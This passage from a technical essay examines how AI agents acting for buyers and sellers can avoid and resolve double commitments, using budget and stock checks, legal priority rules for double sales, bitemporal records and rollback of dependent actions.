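3. *Confirmation.* The hotel's gateway checks its rooms, allocates them and sends a confirmation. If it has too few rooms or the deadline has passed, it records a closure, which rules out any later confirmation of that version.

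A hotel can therefore make offers for the same rooms to several airlines, because it allocates them only at the third step.

The airline's gateway admits an offer *o* only if

*C* + Σ *E*(*r*) + *E*(*o*) ≤ *B*

Here *B* is the budget, *C* is the money already committed, and *E*(*o*) is the maximum exposure, the most that the new deal could cost, cancellation charges included. The sum runs over all outstanding reservations *r*. If the gateway can't put an upper limit on the cost, it refuses to accept without a human. The hotel's gateway confirms only if, for every type of room *k* in the offer,

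*A*ₖ + *q*ₖ(*o*) ≤ *I*ₖ

where *I*ₖ is the number of rooms of that type, *A*ₖ the number already allocated and *q*ₖ(*o*) the number offered.

Suppose a buyer has a budget of 10,000, has committed 4,000 and has reserved 3,500 for acceptances that still await an answer. Its agent wants to accept an offer that could cost 3,000. The gateway refuses because the total would be 4,000 + 3,500 + 3,000 = 10,500. A check that ignored reservations would total only 7,000 and allow the acceptance. If the sellers then confirmed everything, the buyer would owe 500 more than its budget. The gateway could currently admit a deal of up to 2,500. If the sellers ended the deals behind the 3,500 without confirming them, that money would be released and the offer of 3,000 would fit.

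The check and the hold must take place in one database transaction. Otherwise, two agents of the same buyer could both see 2,500 remaining and each accept a deal for 2,000, which would bring the total to 11,500. With the transaction, the database handles the requests one after the other, and the second fails because only 500 is left. The transaction also stores the outgoing acceptance, so if the program crashes before sending it, it can send the stored copy later. The database allows only one acceptance for each version of a deal, so a repeated request can't create a second hold.

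Eberhardt and Habiba prove that the airline's accounted exposure can't exceed its budget under these rules, because every acceptance has passed the check, a confirmation only moves money from "reserved" to "committed", and a closure only frees it. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves a similar result for any number of agents that split a task among themselves, however often they retry. That result covers a single task's budget, so if an owner gives each of two tasks a budget of 10,000 and the account holds 15,000, both tasks can stay within their limits and together overdraw the account, unless a further check covers the owner's total.

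Talea's gateways exist only as a specification. The part that Eberhardt and Habiba have built carries messages between agents in a test environment, without any commercial checks. They also checked every reachable state of an abstract model of two simultaneous deals (448 to 576 states, depending on the setup) and found no violation. When they removed the budget check or the stock check, the model overcommitted. This is useful evidence that both checks are necessary, but not of how real booking systems would behave. Some pieces exist elsewhere. *TrustBound* (2026) describes a payment service whose spending ledger reserves money for each payment attempt in a single step, with tests for restarts and invalid amounts.

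### Why a missed deadline releases nothing

Suppose the airline accepts 120 rooms at 600 dirhams each, and its gateway holds the 72,000 dirhams. The hotel has until 18:00 to decide. It confirms at 17:59, but a network fault delays the message until 18:20. At 18:05 the airline has heard nothing, so it can't tell whether the hotel has decided. If the gateway released the money then and spent it on another hotel, the airline would owe both hotels. Eberhardt and Habiba's abstract model produced this failure when they let it release funds at the deadline.

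In Talea, the airline therefore keeps the hold until it has verified a closure from the hotel, and it can ask for the outcome repeatedly in the meantime. This rule guarantees that every confirmed deal is funded, but a hold can last indefinitely if the hotel stays unreachable. *TrustBound* handles withdrawn permissions in the same way. If an agent has claimed $300 of a $500 trip budget and its owner then withdraws the allowance, the $300 stays reserved because the agent may already have spent it. TrustBound has no automatic way to get unused money back.

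The hotel is in a better position because it makes the final decision. Once the deadline has passed, it can record a closure and sell the rooms to someone else without waiting for anyone. A seller whose agent makes many small promises would benefit from keeping the final decision too, for example by stating that no order is final until the seller confirms it.

### Blocked money, lost sales and overbooking

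A hold that is much larger or longer than the deal turns out to need keeps budget from other uses. *Token Budgets* (2026) describes a test in which three tasks run at once on a shared budget of 60 units. Each must reserve 31 units before it calls a model and gets back whatever it doesn't use. Two reservations would come to 62, so only one task can start, however little it ends up spending. A budget of 93 would admit all three. For the airline, three deals at 72,000, 58,000 and 52,000 dirhams fit into a budget of 200,000 and leave 18,000. If the first hotel stops replying, that isn't nearly enough to book 120 rooms elsewhere, although the 72,000 on hold may turn out to be available.

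Reservations can lose the seller sales. A microscope held for Ada can't go to Ben, and Ada may never collect it. In *BazaarBench*, 14% of the deals agreed under ordinary instructions were incomplete when the run ended. Some were presumably still in progress, but a reservation would have kept other buyers away from every one of these items in the meantime.

Hotels and airlines have long dealt with this by overbooking, which means deliberately accepting more customers than they have places for. Simple arithmetic shows when it pays. Suppose the seller has one unit and has already promised it. Each buyer goes through with the purchase with probability *p*, independently of the other. A sale earns *m*, and letting a buyer down costs *c* in compensation and goodwill. A second promise brings in an extra sale if the first buyer drops out and the second doesn't, and it lets someone down if neither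 drops out. It is worth making only if

(1 − *p*) *m* > *p* *c*

At *p* = 0.9 and a profit of 90, the cost of a broken promise would have to be below 10. For a single microscope, both buyers would turn up 81% of the time. The odds are much better for a large stock of interchangeable places. If a hotel with 100 rooms accepts 105 bookings and each guest arrives with probability 0.9, it runs out of rooms on about 1.7% of nights. (If guests tend to cancel together, say because of a storm, the figure will be different.)

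The owner can allow overbooking of this kind without weakening the check, by raising the limit *I*ₖ from 100 to 105. The gateway enforces the new limit in the same way, and the record shows who raised it and when, so an auditor can tell an overbooking policy from an accident. In *BazaarBench*, the ordinary instructions made availability a hard constraint, so the double promises made under them did not follow such a policy.

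A seller with a single unit has a better option, a conditional promise: C(seller, Ben, Ada withdraws and Ben pays, Ben receives the microscope). The seller can keep both this promise and the one to Ada, so they are not a double commitment. The GPT-5.5 agent with the tablet made a similar offer to the second buyer, with the tablet as a backup. But the platform stored offer terms as plain text and didn't act on them, so nothing stopped the agent from completing both sales. To enforce the condition, a program has to check it before the agent can confirm.

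### What two dates can and cannot do

A bitemporal record is good for finding double commitments. A query can add up the open promises for each product and day and compare the total with the stock. In the microscope shop, this query finds nothing until the clerk's late entry on day 4, and then shows that the double commitment has existed since day 3.

Faster bookkeeping would shorten that delay but wouldn't prevent the clash. Suppose two agents work for a shop with one microscope left. Both look up the stock at 10:00:00, each promises the microscope to a different customer at 10:00:05, and the software correctly records both promises a second later. Preventing the double promise requires a check that both agents have to go through before sending a message, and that can refuse the second promise.

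The same database can prevent double promises if the shop gives each unit its own number and makes every agent insert a reservation before promising a unit. A key that rejects overlapping valid periods, like the one in PostgreSQL 18, then blocks a second reservation for the same unit. This works only if every system that can promise a unit has to reserve it in this database first. Eberhardt and Habiba make the same point about hotels, where a gateway with its own database can't prevent double bookings if other systems can also book the rooms.

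In the microscope shop, the other system was the clerk. The table shows how the stock check handles the shop's two microscopes, first when the clerk's sale goes through the check and then when it doesn't.

| Day | Request | Clerk's sale goes through the check | Clerk's sale bypasses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sale in the shop | 0 + 1 ≤ 2, allowed | Not checked |
| 2 | Promise to Ada | 1 + 1 ≤ 2, allowed | 0 + 1 ≤ 2, allowed |
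| 3 | Promise to Ben | 2 + 1 > 2, refused | 1 + 1 ≤ 2, allowed |

Even a perfect gateway for the agent would therefore have changed nothing in the right-hand column. The seller would have had to connect the shop's till to the same stock record, or set aside stock for online customers and prevent the clerk from selling it. Many small sellers will do neither, and some goods have no single record that everyone who can sell them must consult. Those sellers will sometimes find out on day 4 that they have promised the last microscope twice, and will then have to decide who gets it.

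## Deciding which of two promises prevails

When a seller has promised its last microscope to two buyers, a *priority rule* decides whose claim prevails. Courts have applied such rules for centuries, mostly in disputes over land that an owner sold twice. Different rules depend on different dates, so a record must include all of those dates to support every rule.

The microscope shop has one microscope left on day 4. Suppose Ada and Ben each paid on the day they were promised a microscope, Ada on day 2 and Ben on day 3. To compare the rules, we can treat each paid promise as a sale of that one microscope and imagine a public register where buyers can record their purchases. Microscopes have no such register, and the law treats goods differently from land, but the dates work the same way.

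### First in time

The oldest rule rests on the Latin maxim *nemo dat quod non habet*, which means that nobody can give what they do not have. Open Casebook's *Recording Acts*, teaching materials for law students, illustrates it with George C. Parker, a con artist who specialised in selling the Brooklyn Bridge. His buyers got nothing because he did not own it. The same logic applies to an owner who sells a farm on Tuesday and again on Wednesday, because by Wednesday the farm belongs to Tuesday's buyer. Between two buyers from the same owner, the maxim therefore amounts to "first in time, first in right", so Ada gets the microscope.

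This rule leaves Ben no way to protect himself. On day 3 he can't find out about Ada's purchase unless somebody tells him, and the seller has a reason not to.

It can also be hard to say when a claim arose. In a Minnesota case from 1912, which Open Casebook reprints, L. A. Hughes paid for a vacant lot in 1906, but the deed had a blank for the buyer's name that he didn't fill in until 1910. In 1909 the owner sold the lot again, to two estate agents. The court held that Hughes's deed took effect only when he completed it, so he counted as the later buyer even though he had paid first. He still won under a different rule, because he registered his deed five days before the estate agents registered theirs. An AI agent's promise raises the same difficulty. Ada's claim might date from the agent's message, her reply or her payment, and storing only one of these times decides in advance which one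 counts.

### Race, notice and race-notice

Every US state now has a statute that rewards buyers for entering their deeds in a public register, as Kochan explains in *Dealing with Dirty Deeds*. Registering a deed warns others, who can find the warning by searching the register. The statutes come in three types. Only a few states have a pure race statute, and the others divide about equally between notice and race-notice statutes.

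Under a *race* statute, the first buyer to register wins. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Conveyances, contracts to convey, options, and leases of land* is a race statute under which a sale has no effect against a later paying buyer until the sale is registered. If two documents are registered at the same moment, the one with the lower document number is presumed to come first.

Under a race statute, the buyer who registers first wins even if they knew about an earlier sale. In *Wood v. Lewey* (1910), a North Carolina case in the Caselaw Access Project's free archive of American judgments, Wood tracked down a missing heir and bought her fifth of some family land, part of which lay under a new school. But the wrong kind of official had certified her signature, which made Wood's registration void. The heir then offered Wood his money back and transferred her share to her mother, who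 sold the part under the school to the county school board. The board registered its deed, although it knew of Wood's purchase. Wood had his own deed certified again, registered it and sued, but he lost. The court said, "No notice, however full and formal, can supply notice by registration." The result would have been different if the board had set out to defraud him, but knowledge alone was not fraud.

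Under a *notice* statute, a later buyer wins if they paid and had no *notice* of the earlier sale, meaning they didn't know of it and wouldn't have learned of it from a reasonable check. The Texas Legislature's *Property Code* makes an unregistered sale void against such a buyer. Once the later purchase is complete, that buyer prevails even if the earlier buyer registers first, according to UT Law CLE's *Notice*, a guide to the Texas standards.

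Under a *race-notice* statute, such as Alaska's, a later buyer prevails over an earlier one only if the later buyer bought in good faith and registered first.

A Florida court applied all three tests to one set of facts in *Argent v. Wachovia* (2010), another case in Open Casebook. A couple borrowed $90,000 from Olympus on 31 August 2004 and $65,000 from Argent on 10 December, with the same property as security for both loans. Argent didn't know about the Olympus mortgage, which Olympus didn't register until 5 January 2005. Argent registered its own on 31 January. Wachovia, which had taken over the Olympus mortgage, would have won under a race or race-notice statute because Olympus registered first. Argent would win under a notice statute because the Olympus mortgage wasn't on the register when Argent made its loan. The trial judge had read Florida's statute as race-notice, but the appeal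 court held that it was a notice statute, so Argent's mortgage took priority.

### The last microscope under four rules

The right-hand column restates each rule using the dates in a bitemporal record. These restatements are inferences, because property lawyers don't use this vocabulary.

| Rule | Ben, the later buyer, wins if | Date to look up |
|---|---|---|
| First in time | Never | When each claim arose (valid time) |
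| Race | He registers before Ada | When each claim entered the register (transaction time) |
| Notice | He had no notice of Ada's claim when he bought | What the register showed at his purchase (an as-of query with that moment as its cutoff) |
| Race-notice | He had no notice and registers before Ada | Transaction time, plus the same as-of query |

Three versions of the week show how the results diverge. Ada's purchase is always on day 2 and Ben's on day 3.

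| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Ben know of Ada's purchase? | No | Yes | No |
| Ada registers | Day 5 | Day 5 | Day 4 |
| Ben registers | Day 3 | Day 3 | Day 6 |
| **First in time** | Ada | Ada | Ada |
| **Race** | Ben | Ben | Ada |
| **Notice** | Ben | Ada | Ben |
| **Race-notice** | Ben | Ada | Ada |

In Case 1, Ben did everything right and Ada waited three days, so every rule that takes account of the register favours him. In Case 2, Ben knew the seller had already sold what he was buying, and only the race rule disregards that. Case 3 has the same pattern as *Argent*. Ben bought in good faith but was slow to register, and Ada registered first.

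The pattern follows from one constraint, that nobody can register a purchase before making it. Write *b* for the time of Ben's purchase, *B* for his registration and *A* for Ada's. Then *b* ≤ *B*, and an unaware Ben wins under each rule as follows:

notice: *b* < *A*

race-notice: *B* < *A*

If Ben registers before Ada (*B* < *A*), the register can't have shown her claim when he bought, so if he didn't know of it otherwise, he wins under both race-notice and notice. The two rules disagree only when Ada registers after Ben's purchase but before his registration (*b* < *A* < *B*).

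The date of payment can also change the result. According to Kochan, the information available when the buyer has to pay matters most. If Ben had agreed to buy on day 3 but paid on day 5, he could have seen Ada's day 4 entry before paying, and he would lose Case 3 under all four rules. A record of promises that omits payment dates can't distinguish this version of the week from the original.

### What the later buyer should have known

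Kochan distinguishes three kinds of notice. A buyer has *actual notice* if they know of the earlier claim. They have *record notice* if the claim is in the public register, even if they never looked. They have *inquiry notice* if something should have made them ask, and a buyer who doesn't ask counts as knowing what they would have learned by asking.

Inquiry notice is the hardest of these to apply. Carol Rose's *Crystals and Mud in Property Law* (1988), which Open Casebook excerpts, mentions a case in which a man with an unregistered claim had shovelled manure onto the land. The court held that this gave a later buyer inquiry notice, because the buyer should have asked where the manure came from. In the microscope shop, suppose the agent had written to Ben, "There is one left, and another customer is interested." A cautious buyer would probably have asked whether the other customer had already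 paid. The agent's action record contains the exact message, so it shows what the agent told Ben, but not what he heard from anyone else.

Record notice is less simple than it seems, because a claim can be in a register where no searcher would find it. Courts disagree about who should bear the loss when that happens.

| Place | What went wrong | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | A clerk files a deed but indexes it wrongly or late | The searcher: notice starts with the filing |
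| Florida | A clerk gives a deed its official number but indexes it wrongly | The searcher: the deed still counts as registered |
| Ohio | The index lists a debt against "Bolen" and the owner is called Bolan | The creditor: the entry gives no notice |
| Indiana | A clerk stamps the sale of a house at 2:24 pm and the neighbours' right to use its driveway at 2:25 pm | The neighbours: a searcher stops looking under the old owner's name at the sale |

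The Indiana neighbours signed their agreement on the same day as the sale, but lost the right against a later buyer of the house because of a one-minute difference in recording times. The Ohio court considered that a more lenient rule would require anyone searching for Bolan to also try Bolen, Bolin, Bowlin, Bowlan, Bowlen and other spellings.

Software has the same gap between receiving an entry and making it findable. A database may timestamp a row several minutes before other users can see it, or store a promise under "microscope, type 2" when everyone searches for "type II". A system that uses priority rules must therefore specify which moment counts. It is fairer to a later buyer to use the moment when an ordinary search would first have returned the entry.

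### How far back a correction reaches

So far the dates in the register have been right, even if they were entered late. But if somebody later shows that an entry was wrong, does the correction apply only from then on, or does it also defeat the claims of people who relied on the old entry?

Lawyers distinguish between void and voidable underlying transactions. A *void* transaction, such as a sale with a forged signature, never had any legal effect. If somebody forged Ada's order, for example, her claim disappears from day 2 onward, and Ben has no rival. A *voidable* transaction, such as a sale obtained by lying, is effective until the wronged party cancels it. Cancelling it usually undoes the deal between the two parties from the beginning, but a third person who bought in good faith before the cancellation generally keeps what they bought.

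A transaction can also fail because the agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another, had no authority to make it. Taylor Wessing's *Court orders rectification of the register* (2018) summarises an English case about property transfers that a company had not authorised. The court accepted that an agent's unauthorised act doesn't bind the principal towards people who had notice that the agent was exceeding its authority. It ordered the land registry to show the company as owner of one property again, and to enter the company's mortgage on another property ahead of a later mortgage.

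The state may guarantee the contents of an official land register. In England and Wales, a person registered as owner counts as the legal owner even if the sale behind the entry was defective. To change that, a court or the registrar has to *rectify* the register, which means correcting a mistake in a way that harms somebody's registered rights.

*Gold Harp Properties Ltd v Macleod and Others* (2014) concerned the unconverted top floor of a building in Kensington. Lees's *Rectification of the register* sets out the facts. The claimants held 135-year leases, each covering half of the floor. When they paid their ground rent late, the building's owner sent in bailiffs, who repossessed the floor unlawfully. The registry, unaware that the repossession was unlawful, removed the leases from the register in August 2009. The owner had meanwhile granted a new lease of the whole floor, and that lease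 passed to Gold Harp, a company controlled by the owner's father.

The law lets courts change priority "for the future". Gold Harp argued that the old leases could therefore return to the register but would outrank only interests created after their return. The Court of Appeal instead put them ahead of Gold Harp's existing lease. It held that "for the future" limited only the consequences, so the claimants could take over the space from the date of the order, but Gold Harp would owe nothing for having used it before then. In a bitemporal record, the restored leases would have their original valid time and a new transaction time, and nobody would be liable for having acted on the record while the leases were missing from it.

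Lees thinks the court read the statute correctly but is uneasy about the effect on innocent buyers. The court spoke of giving a lease the priority it would have had without the mistake, but without the mistake the later buyer might never have bought. This was easy to overlook in *Gold Harp*, where the company belonged to the man behind the scheme. *Can Land Register rectification be retrospective?*, in Solicitors Journal, also notes that rectification can harm people who acted in good faith while the register was clear. In another case, reported by Estates Gazette, the registry had failed to enter a notice against a property before its sale. The court confirmed that it had the power to change priorities but refused to rectify the register against the buyers.

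### An application that vanished for four years

Estates Gazette's *Franks and another v Bedward and another* reports a dispute over the log that sets priority. In April 2005, Mr and Mrs Franks applied for ownership of a strip of their neighbours' land that they said they had fenced off since 1989. At 10:03:08 on 18 April, the registry entered the application in its *day list*, which records the time of each pending application to the second. If such an application succeeds, the new ownership takes effect from the time of entry, and anyone who searches in the meantime sees that the application is pending.

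In June 2006 an adjudicator cancelled the application over missed procedural steps, and the registrar deleted it from the list. A judge reversed the cancellation a year later, but nobody told the registrar until December 2008. By then two lenders had registered mortgages on the neighbours' property, including the strip. A search during that period would not have shown the Franks' application.

The registrar refused to restore the old date, arguing that a real-time list cannot contain a backdated entry and that lenders must be able to trust search results. A majority of the Court of Appeal disagreed, partly because the registrar already backdated entries to correct the registry's own mistakes, though never to change priorities. The application went back on the list with its 2005 date. The two lenders received permission to ask for a different order, but neither did.

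The High Court of Justice's *Franks & Anor v Bedward & Anor* (2010), the decision under appeal, explains why either remedy could cause a loss. Full restoration could cost the lenders money, and a new date could cause the Franks to lose their claim, apparently with no compensation in either case. When the judge reversed the cancellation in June 2007, there were not yet any lenders to harm, so prompt notification would have avoided the conflict. A visible entry such as "cancelled, may be appealed" in place of a deletion would also have avoided it.

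### Why backdating should not buy priority

These disputes support designing records of promises so that backdating an entry does not give it priority. If priority followed valid time, which people supply themselves, anyone who could write to the record could enter a claim today, date it to day 1 and outrank every buyer since. Searching the record could not protect those buyers, because the backdated entry didn't exist when they searched. A late claim should therefore rank only from the time the system recorded it when it competes with the claim of someone who relied on the record in the meantime.

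An honest buyer who records a purchase late loses little under this rule. If Ada enters her day 2 purchase on day 5, she still outranks anyone who buys after day 5, because they can see her entry, and anyone who bought before then but knew about her purchase. She loses only to someone like Ben in Case 1, who bought before her entry appeared and had no reason to suspect an earlier sale.

The rule is harder on the victim of a clerical error. Rose imagines a clerk dropping a correct deed behind the radiator. Suppose this happens to Ada's claim on day 2 and the clerk finds it on day 5. Ada did everything she should have, yet if priority depends only on the date of entry, she ranks behind Ben.

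Her position differs from a backdater's because of the evidence for the earlier date.

| Why Ada's claim appears on day 5 | Evidence for day 2 | Ranking against a buyer who relied on the record in between |
|---|---|---|
| She registered late | Her own statement | From day 5 |
| A clerk mislaid the claim after the system had stamped it | The system's receipt | A person decides after hearing both sides |
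| A clerk deleted her entry by mistake | The closed row, with its original transaction time | A person decides after hearing both sides |

In the last two rows, the system's clock supplied the earlier date, so accepting it doesn't reward backdating. The rule still holds in a slightly narrower form, in which a date that somebody states afterwards should never improve a claim's rank, but a date that the system set at the time may. Ben, however, searched on day 3 and found nothing. Both buyers are innocent and there is only one microscope, so no rule about dates can satisfy them both. Software can detect the conflict and notify them, as the judge in *Franks* had the registrar notify the lenders. Whoever runs the register caused the loss, so there is a good case for making them compensate the buyer who doesn't get the microscope.

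The rule should also rank only competing claims to things the seller still has, and treat a completed handover as a fact about the stock. The clerk entered the shop sale after both promises, so if the rule covered that sale, the shop customer would rank last and have to return the microscope.

### Land registers with two times

A register can apply any of this only if it keeps superseded entries. Thompson and van Oosterom (2021), in *Bi-temporal foundation for LADM v2*, argue for keeping both valid time and transaction time in land records. Their paper was a contribution to the second edition of the Land Administration Domain Model (LADM), an international standard for describing such records. The international vocabulary for geographic data already defined both times, but Thompson and van Oosterom note that land databases that keep any history often keep only one timeline.

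Land offices have a particular reason to want two timelines. As surveys become more accurate, officials keep improving the recorded position of boundaries that have not moved. Staff call this an "upgrade" and a real change on the ground an "update", but their databases don't distinguish between them. Queensland's first digital property map contained gaps and overlaps between plots. Officials fixed them within a few years, but anyone who queries the map as of those early years still gets the faulty version.

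With both times, an official can look up what the office believed in 2017 about where a property's boundaries were in 1994. Thompson and van Oosterom want this mainly for reviewing old decisions. The same query would show what the register showed a buyer on the day of purchase, and whether the buyer had notice depends on that.

### Clear rules and the pull of exceptions

Rose calls clear-cut rules "crystals" and case-by-case judgement "mud", and argues that property law keeps moving between the two. Early recording laws, from Henry VIII's attempt in 1536 to the Massachusetts act of 1640, read like pure race statutes. Courts then had to deal with buyers who forgot to register, clerks who misfiled deeds, and people who knowingly bought land that somebody else had paid for. Judges found it intolerable to reward the last group, so they began to ask what a buyer knew or should have known, and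 most legislatures followed. Later reformers tried to restore certainty with official certificates of ownership that would list every valid claim, but courts in some places brought notice back into that system too.

*Franks* fits the pattern well. The registrar defended the clear rule, and the court made an exception for a couple who would otherwise have lost their claim through other people's errors. North Carolina fits it less well. By 1910 its courts had applied the race statute strictly for 25 years, and when Wood cited a decision that seemed more lenient, the judges read it narrowly. Rose acknowledges that a few states have resisted the drift, so it is only a tendency.

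The case for the clear rule is strong. A buyer can check a register in an afternoon but can't know what a court will later think they should have asked about. The North Carolina judges held that treating knowledge as fraud "would defeat the entire object of that law". Vague rules cost money even when nobody sues. Rose describes how a title insurance industry grew up to calm buyers' doubts. A rule that software can apply is very useful to a seller whose agent makes hundreds of small promises a day.

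The argument for exceptions is that strict rules can cause large losses. Someone who makes a trivial slip can lose a farm, possibly to a person who saw the slip and exploited it. Rose calls such rules a "booby trap" for this reason. A rule that ignores what the buyer knew also invites abuse by agents. A buyer's agent that detects an unregistered sale and can file its buyer's purchase within a second would win every race to register.

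For promises like those to Ada and Ben, software can sensibly apply a race-notice rule to ordinary conflicts and refer a conflict to a person if there is evidence of deception or of an error in the record. This leaves few enough exceptions for someone to consider each one properly.

Kochan would rather reduce the number of conflicts. He proposes an online service where buyers post a claim as soon as they buy, before the official register has processed it. Later buyers would then be expected to investigate the claim, so fewer of them could say that they bought without notice. Kochan admits that people could misuse the service. Official registers are vulnerable too. In 2008 the New York *Daily News* registered a fake deed to the Empire State Building, bearing a false notary's stamp, and the clerks didn't check it. Rose adds that easy registration attracts so many claims that searching becomes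 a burden. If agents could post claims for free, the real ones might become hard to find among tentative offers.

### Where the comparison with land ends

Recording statutes cover land, so they don't govern most promises that an agent makes. Some also expressly exempt transactions governed by other law. Justia's *2019 North Carolina General Statutes* (2019) includes a registration rule that exempts any transaction under the Uniform Commercial Code, the American code that covers sales of goods. A microscope falls under sales law, where the result can depend on whether ownership has passed and who has the goods. In both England and the United States, a buyer who pays a dealer but leaves the goods in the shop generally risks losing them to a later buyer who takes delivery in good faith. If Ben collected the microscope on day 4, that might matter more than any date in a register.

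Perhaps neither Ada nor Ben owns the microscope yet. A seller can validly promise the same microscope to two buyers, because *nemo dat* restricts only transfers, and a promise to deliver is not a transfer. Many of an agent's other promises, such as promises of a repair appointment or a consultant's afternoon, don't involve anything that can be owned.

The imaginary public register is the biggest simplification. Record notice is fair to a buyer only because the buyer can search the register. Ben can't search the seller's private log, so Ada's day 2 entry gives him no notice, however accurate it is. The log can still show the order of the promises. Since the seller's software records each promise as the agent sends it, a first-in-time rule and a first-recorded rule give the same result, and both favour Ada. A notice rule would favour Ben if he didn't know about Ada's promise. The seller may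 adopt either approach as its own policy, preferably before a conflict arises, but neither customer has agreed to it and a court may not follow it.

A priority rule decides only who gets the microscope. The other buyer can usually still claim damages from the seller, as Kochan notes of landowners who sell the same land twice. Damages may be a poor substitute for land, because no two plots are quite the same, but a seller of microscopes can often order another one, and that may cost less than arguing about which customer came first.

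## Undoing actions that rested on a corrected fact

Suppose that on day 3 Ben asked for his promised microscope to be delivered instead of collecting it, so the agent booked a courier for day 6 and sent him an invoice for the microscope and the delivery. Both actions depended on the promise, which depended on the wrong stock figure. When the clerk enters the late sale on day 4, the seller has to find everything that followed from that figure, keep what is still sound and correct the rest.

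### Three things called rollback

People use "rollback" for restoring an agent's memory, restoring other data the operator controls, and making up for effects on other people. The last is really compensation, because the seller can't make Ben unread a message and can only take a new action that offsets the old one.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) makes a similar distinction. An agent's *epistemic state* is the text and information it has accumulated, which software can always cut back to an earlier point. Its *world state* is what its actions have changed outside it, and how much of that can be undone depends on the action.

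| Class of action | Meaning | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing outside | Looking up the stock |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Marking a web listing as reserved |
| Compensable | No exact inverse, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Booking a courier, who charges a fee for cancellation |
| Irreversible | No remedy, or only a prohibitively expensive one | Telling Ben what Ada paid |

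(Programmers usually call an action idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a price to 900 is idempotent in that sense, although it does change something.)

Zhai and colleagues argue that no improvement in the model or its planning can make an action easier to undo once the agent has taken it. Better tools can, and so can doing the work in a better order. If the agent had waited until day 5 to book Ben's courier, the seller would have had no booking to cancel.

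Research on this is scarce. *Always-On Agents*, the survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of the 435 works it reviewed, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None of the works from before 2025 had a rollback mechanism. The 27 include works on restoring memories and rolling back half-finished workflows, as well as on reversing outside effects, so even fewer would help with Ben's courier.

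### From the corrected row to the actions

The procedure below is an inference. It combines as-of queries with dependency tracing. Several research systems use dependency tracing, but none of them applies it to a bitemporal record of promises.

1. *Find* every action that read the corrected row, and every action that depended on one of those.
2. *Re-evaluate* each action under the rule that governed it, using the corrected record for the day of the action.
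3. *Leave* the actions that the rule would still have allowed.
4. *Repair* the rest, starting with those on which nothing else depends.

The search relies on action records that identify the exact version of each fact the agent read. In the shop, the corrected row is "two in stock" from day 0. Suppose the agent had also used that row on day 0 to tell a school how many microscopes the shop had.

| Day | Action | Link to the corrected row | Result under the corrected record | Repair |
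|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tells a school that two are in stock | Read it | Two in stock that day, so correct | None |
| 2 | Promises one to Ada | Read it | 1 − 0 = 1 free, allowed | None |
| 3 | Promises one to Ben | Read it | 1 − 1 = 0 free, not allowed | Withdraw, apologise and offer a remedy |
| 3 | Books Ben's courier | Depends on the promise to Ben | Nothing to deliver | Cancel |
| 3 | Sends Ben an invoice | Depends on the promise and the courier | Nothing to charge for | Send a credit note |

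The answer to the school stands because the correction changes the stock only from day 1 onwards. The promise to Ada also stands because one microscope was enough for her. A program that undid everything connected with the corrected row would have broken that promise and sent the school an unnecessary apology.

Re-evaluation applies a rule ("promise only what is free") to the corrected figures, so the same inputs always give the same answer. Asking the model what it would have done with the right figure would be less reliable because its answers vary. Some decisions, such as how large a discount to offer, have no such rule and may need a person to review them. A promise that fails this check doesn't put the agent at fault, since the records on day 3 supported it.

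The seller undoes the actions in reverse order, starting with the invoice, then the courier booking, then the promise, so that no remaining action depends on one already withdrawn. If the seller withdrew the promise first and the software then crashed, Ben would still have an invoice for a microscope he wasn't going to get. Deadlines can justify a different order. If the courier charges for cancellations after noon, the seller should cancel that booking first.

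The agent did make the promise to Ben, so the software should record it in the bitemporal table as valid from day 3 until the seller withdraws it, along with the reason it ended. It shouldn't record that the promise never existed. Only the stock figure was wrong, so only that figure needs a retroactive correction.

### If the priority rule favours Ben

In the table, the software checks Ada's promise before Ben's, on the assumption that the earlier promise takes priority. If the seller's priority rule gives Ben the microscope, the software should check his promise first.

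| Checked first | Promise to Ada | Promise to Ben | Actions to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 − 0 = 1, allowed | 1 − 1 = 0, not allowed | Invoice, courier booking, promise to Ben |
| Ben | 1 − 1 = 0, not allowed | 1 − 0 = 1, allowed | Promise to Ada, and anything that depended on it |

If Ben gets the microscope, his courier and invoice stay as they are, and Ada gets the apology, along with a refund if she has paid. The seller therefore has to decide who gets the microscope before the software repairs anything. A program that cancelled Ben's courier as soon as the clerk entered the sale might have to book it again an hour later, perhaps at a higher price. If the seller can get another microscope by day 6, neither promise needs undoing.

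### How complete the links have to be

*DeepRewind* (2026) applies the idea of following such links to agents that write research reports. It traces the idea to "truth-maintenance" programs of the 1970s, which recorded the justification for each belief so that they could retract whatever depended on a bad assumption.

Retinraj (2026) tested how well it works when the links come from an agent's own reads, in *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* Agents planned 120 invented workflows in purchasing, scheduling and resource allocation, and the facts then changed four times. After each change, the model recomputed either every decision or only a few that the software selected by following the links. The percentages show how often the whole plan was right afterwards.

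| Method | Decisions rechecked per change | Plans right, gpt-6-luna | Plans right, gpt-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck everything | 14.7 | 99.4% | 100% |
| Follow links drawn from the agent's reads | 5.8 and 5.4 | 87.6% | 73.3% |
| Follow a complete set of links | 6.1 | 98.0% | 100% |

Following links was sound, but the links drawn from the agent's reads were incomplete. An agent that had found supplier A suitable might never have read the entries for B and C, so when A later became unsuitable, the agent's links did not lead to the alternatives. The model gpt-6.1-sol read fewer of the relevant records than gpt-6-luna and did worse with the links drawn from its reads. In a smaller test, no plan was right after about 30% of the links were deleted, and 9.2% were right when only direct links were followed. The read-based method rechecked far fewer decisions but saved only 3% to 10% of the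 total cost, because extracting the links was expensive.

These results suggest that it makes sense for a seller to check every open promise for a product against the corrected stock, but act only on those that fail. The check takes little effort and disturbs nobody. Links matter more for finding what depends on a failed promise, such as the courier booking and the invoice, which were made without using the stock figure. Retinraj's agents only made plans, though, and the experiment didn't test retroactive corrections.

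*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a check for independent support. Suppose Ben's courier was also going to bring him a lamp he had ordered separately. The courier booking depends on the failed promise but still has a purpose, so the seller should change it instead of cancelling it. In the paper's system, a step survives if it cites at least one source that the fault didn't affect. This test is too lenient for promises. If the agent had also looked up the price before it wrote to Ben, the correct price list would be enough for the promise to survive, even though the shop had no microscope to sell him. Re-evaluating the rule itself avoids this error.

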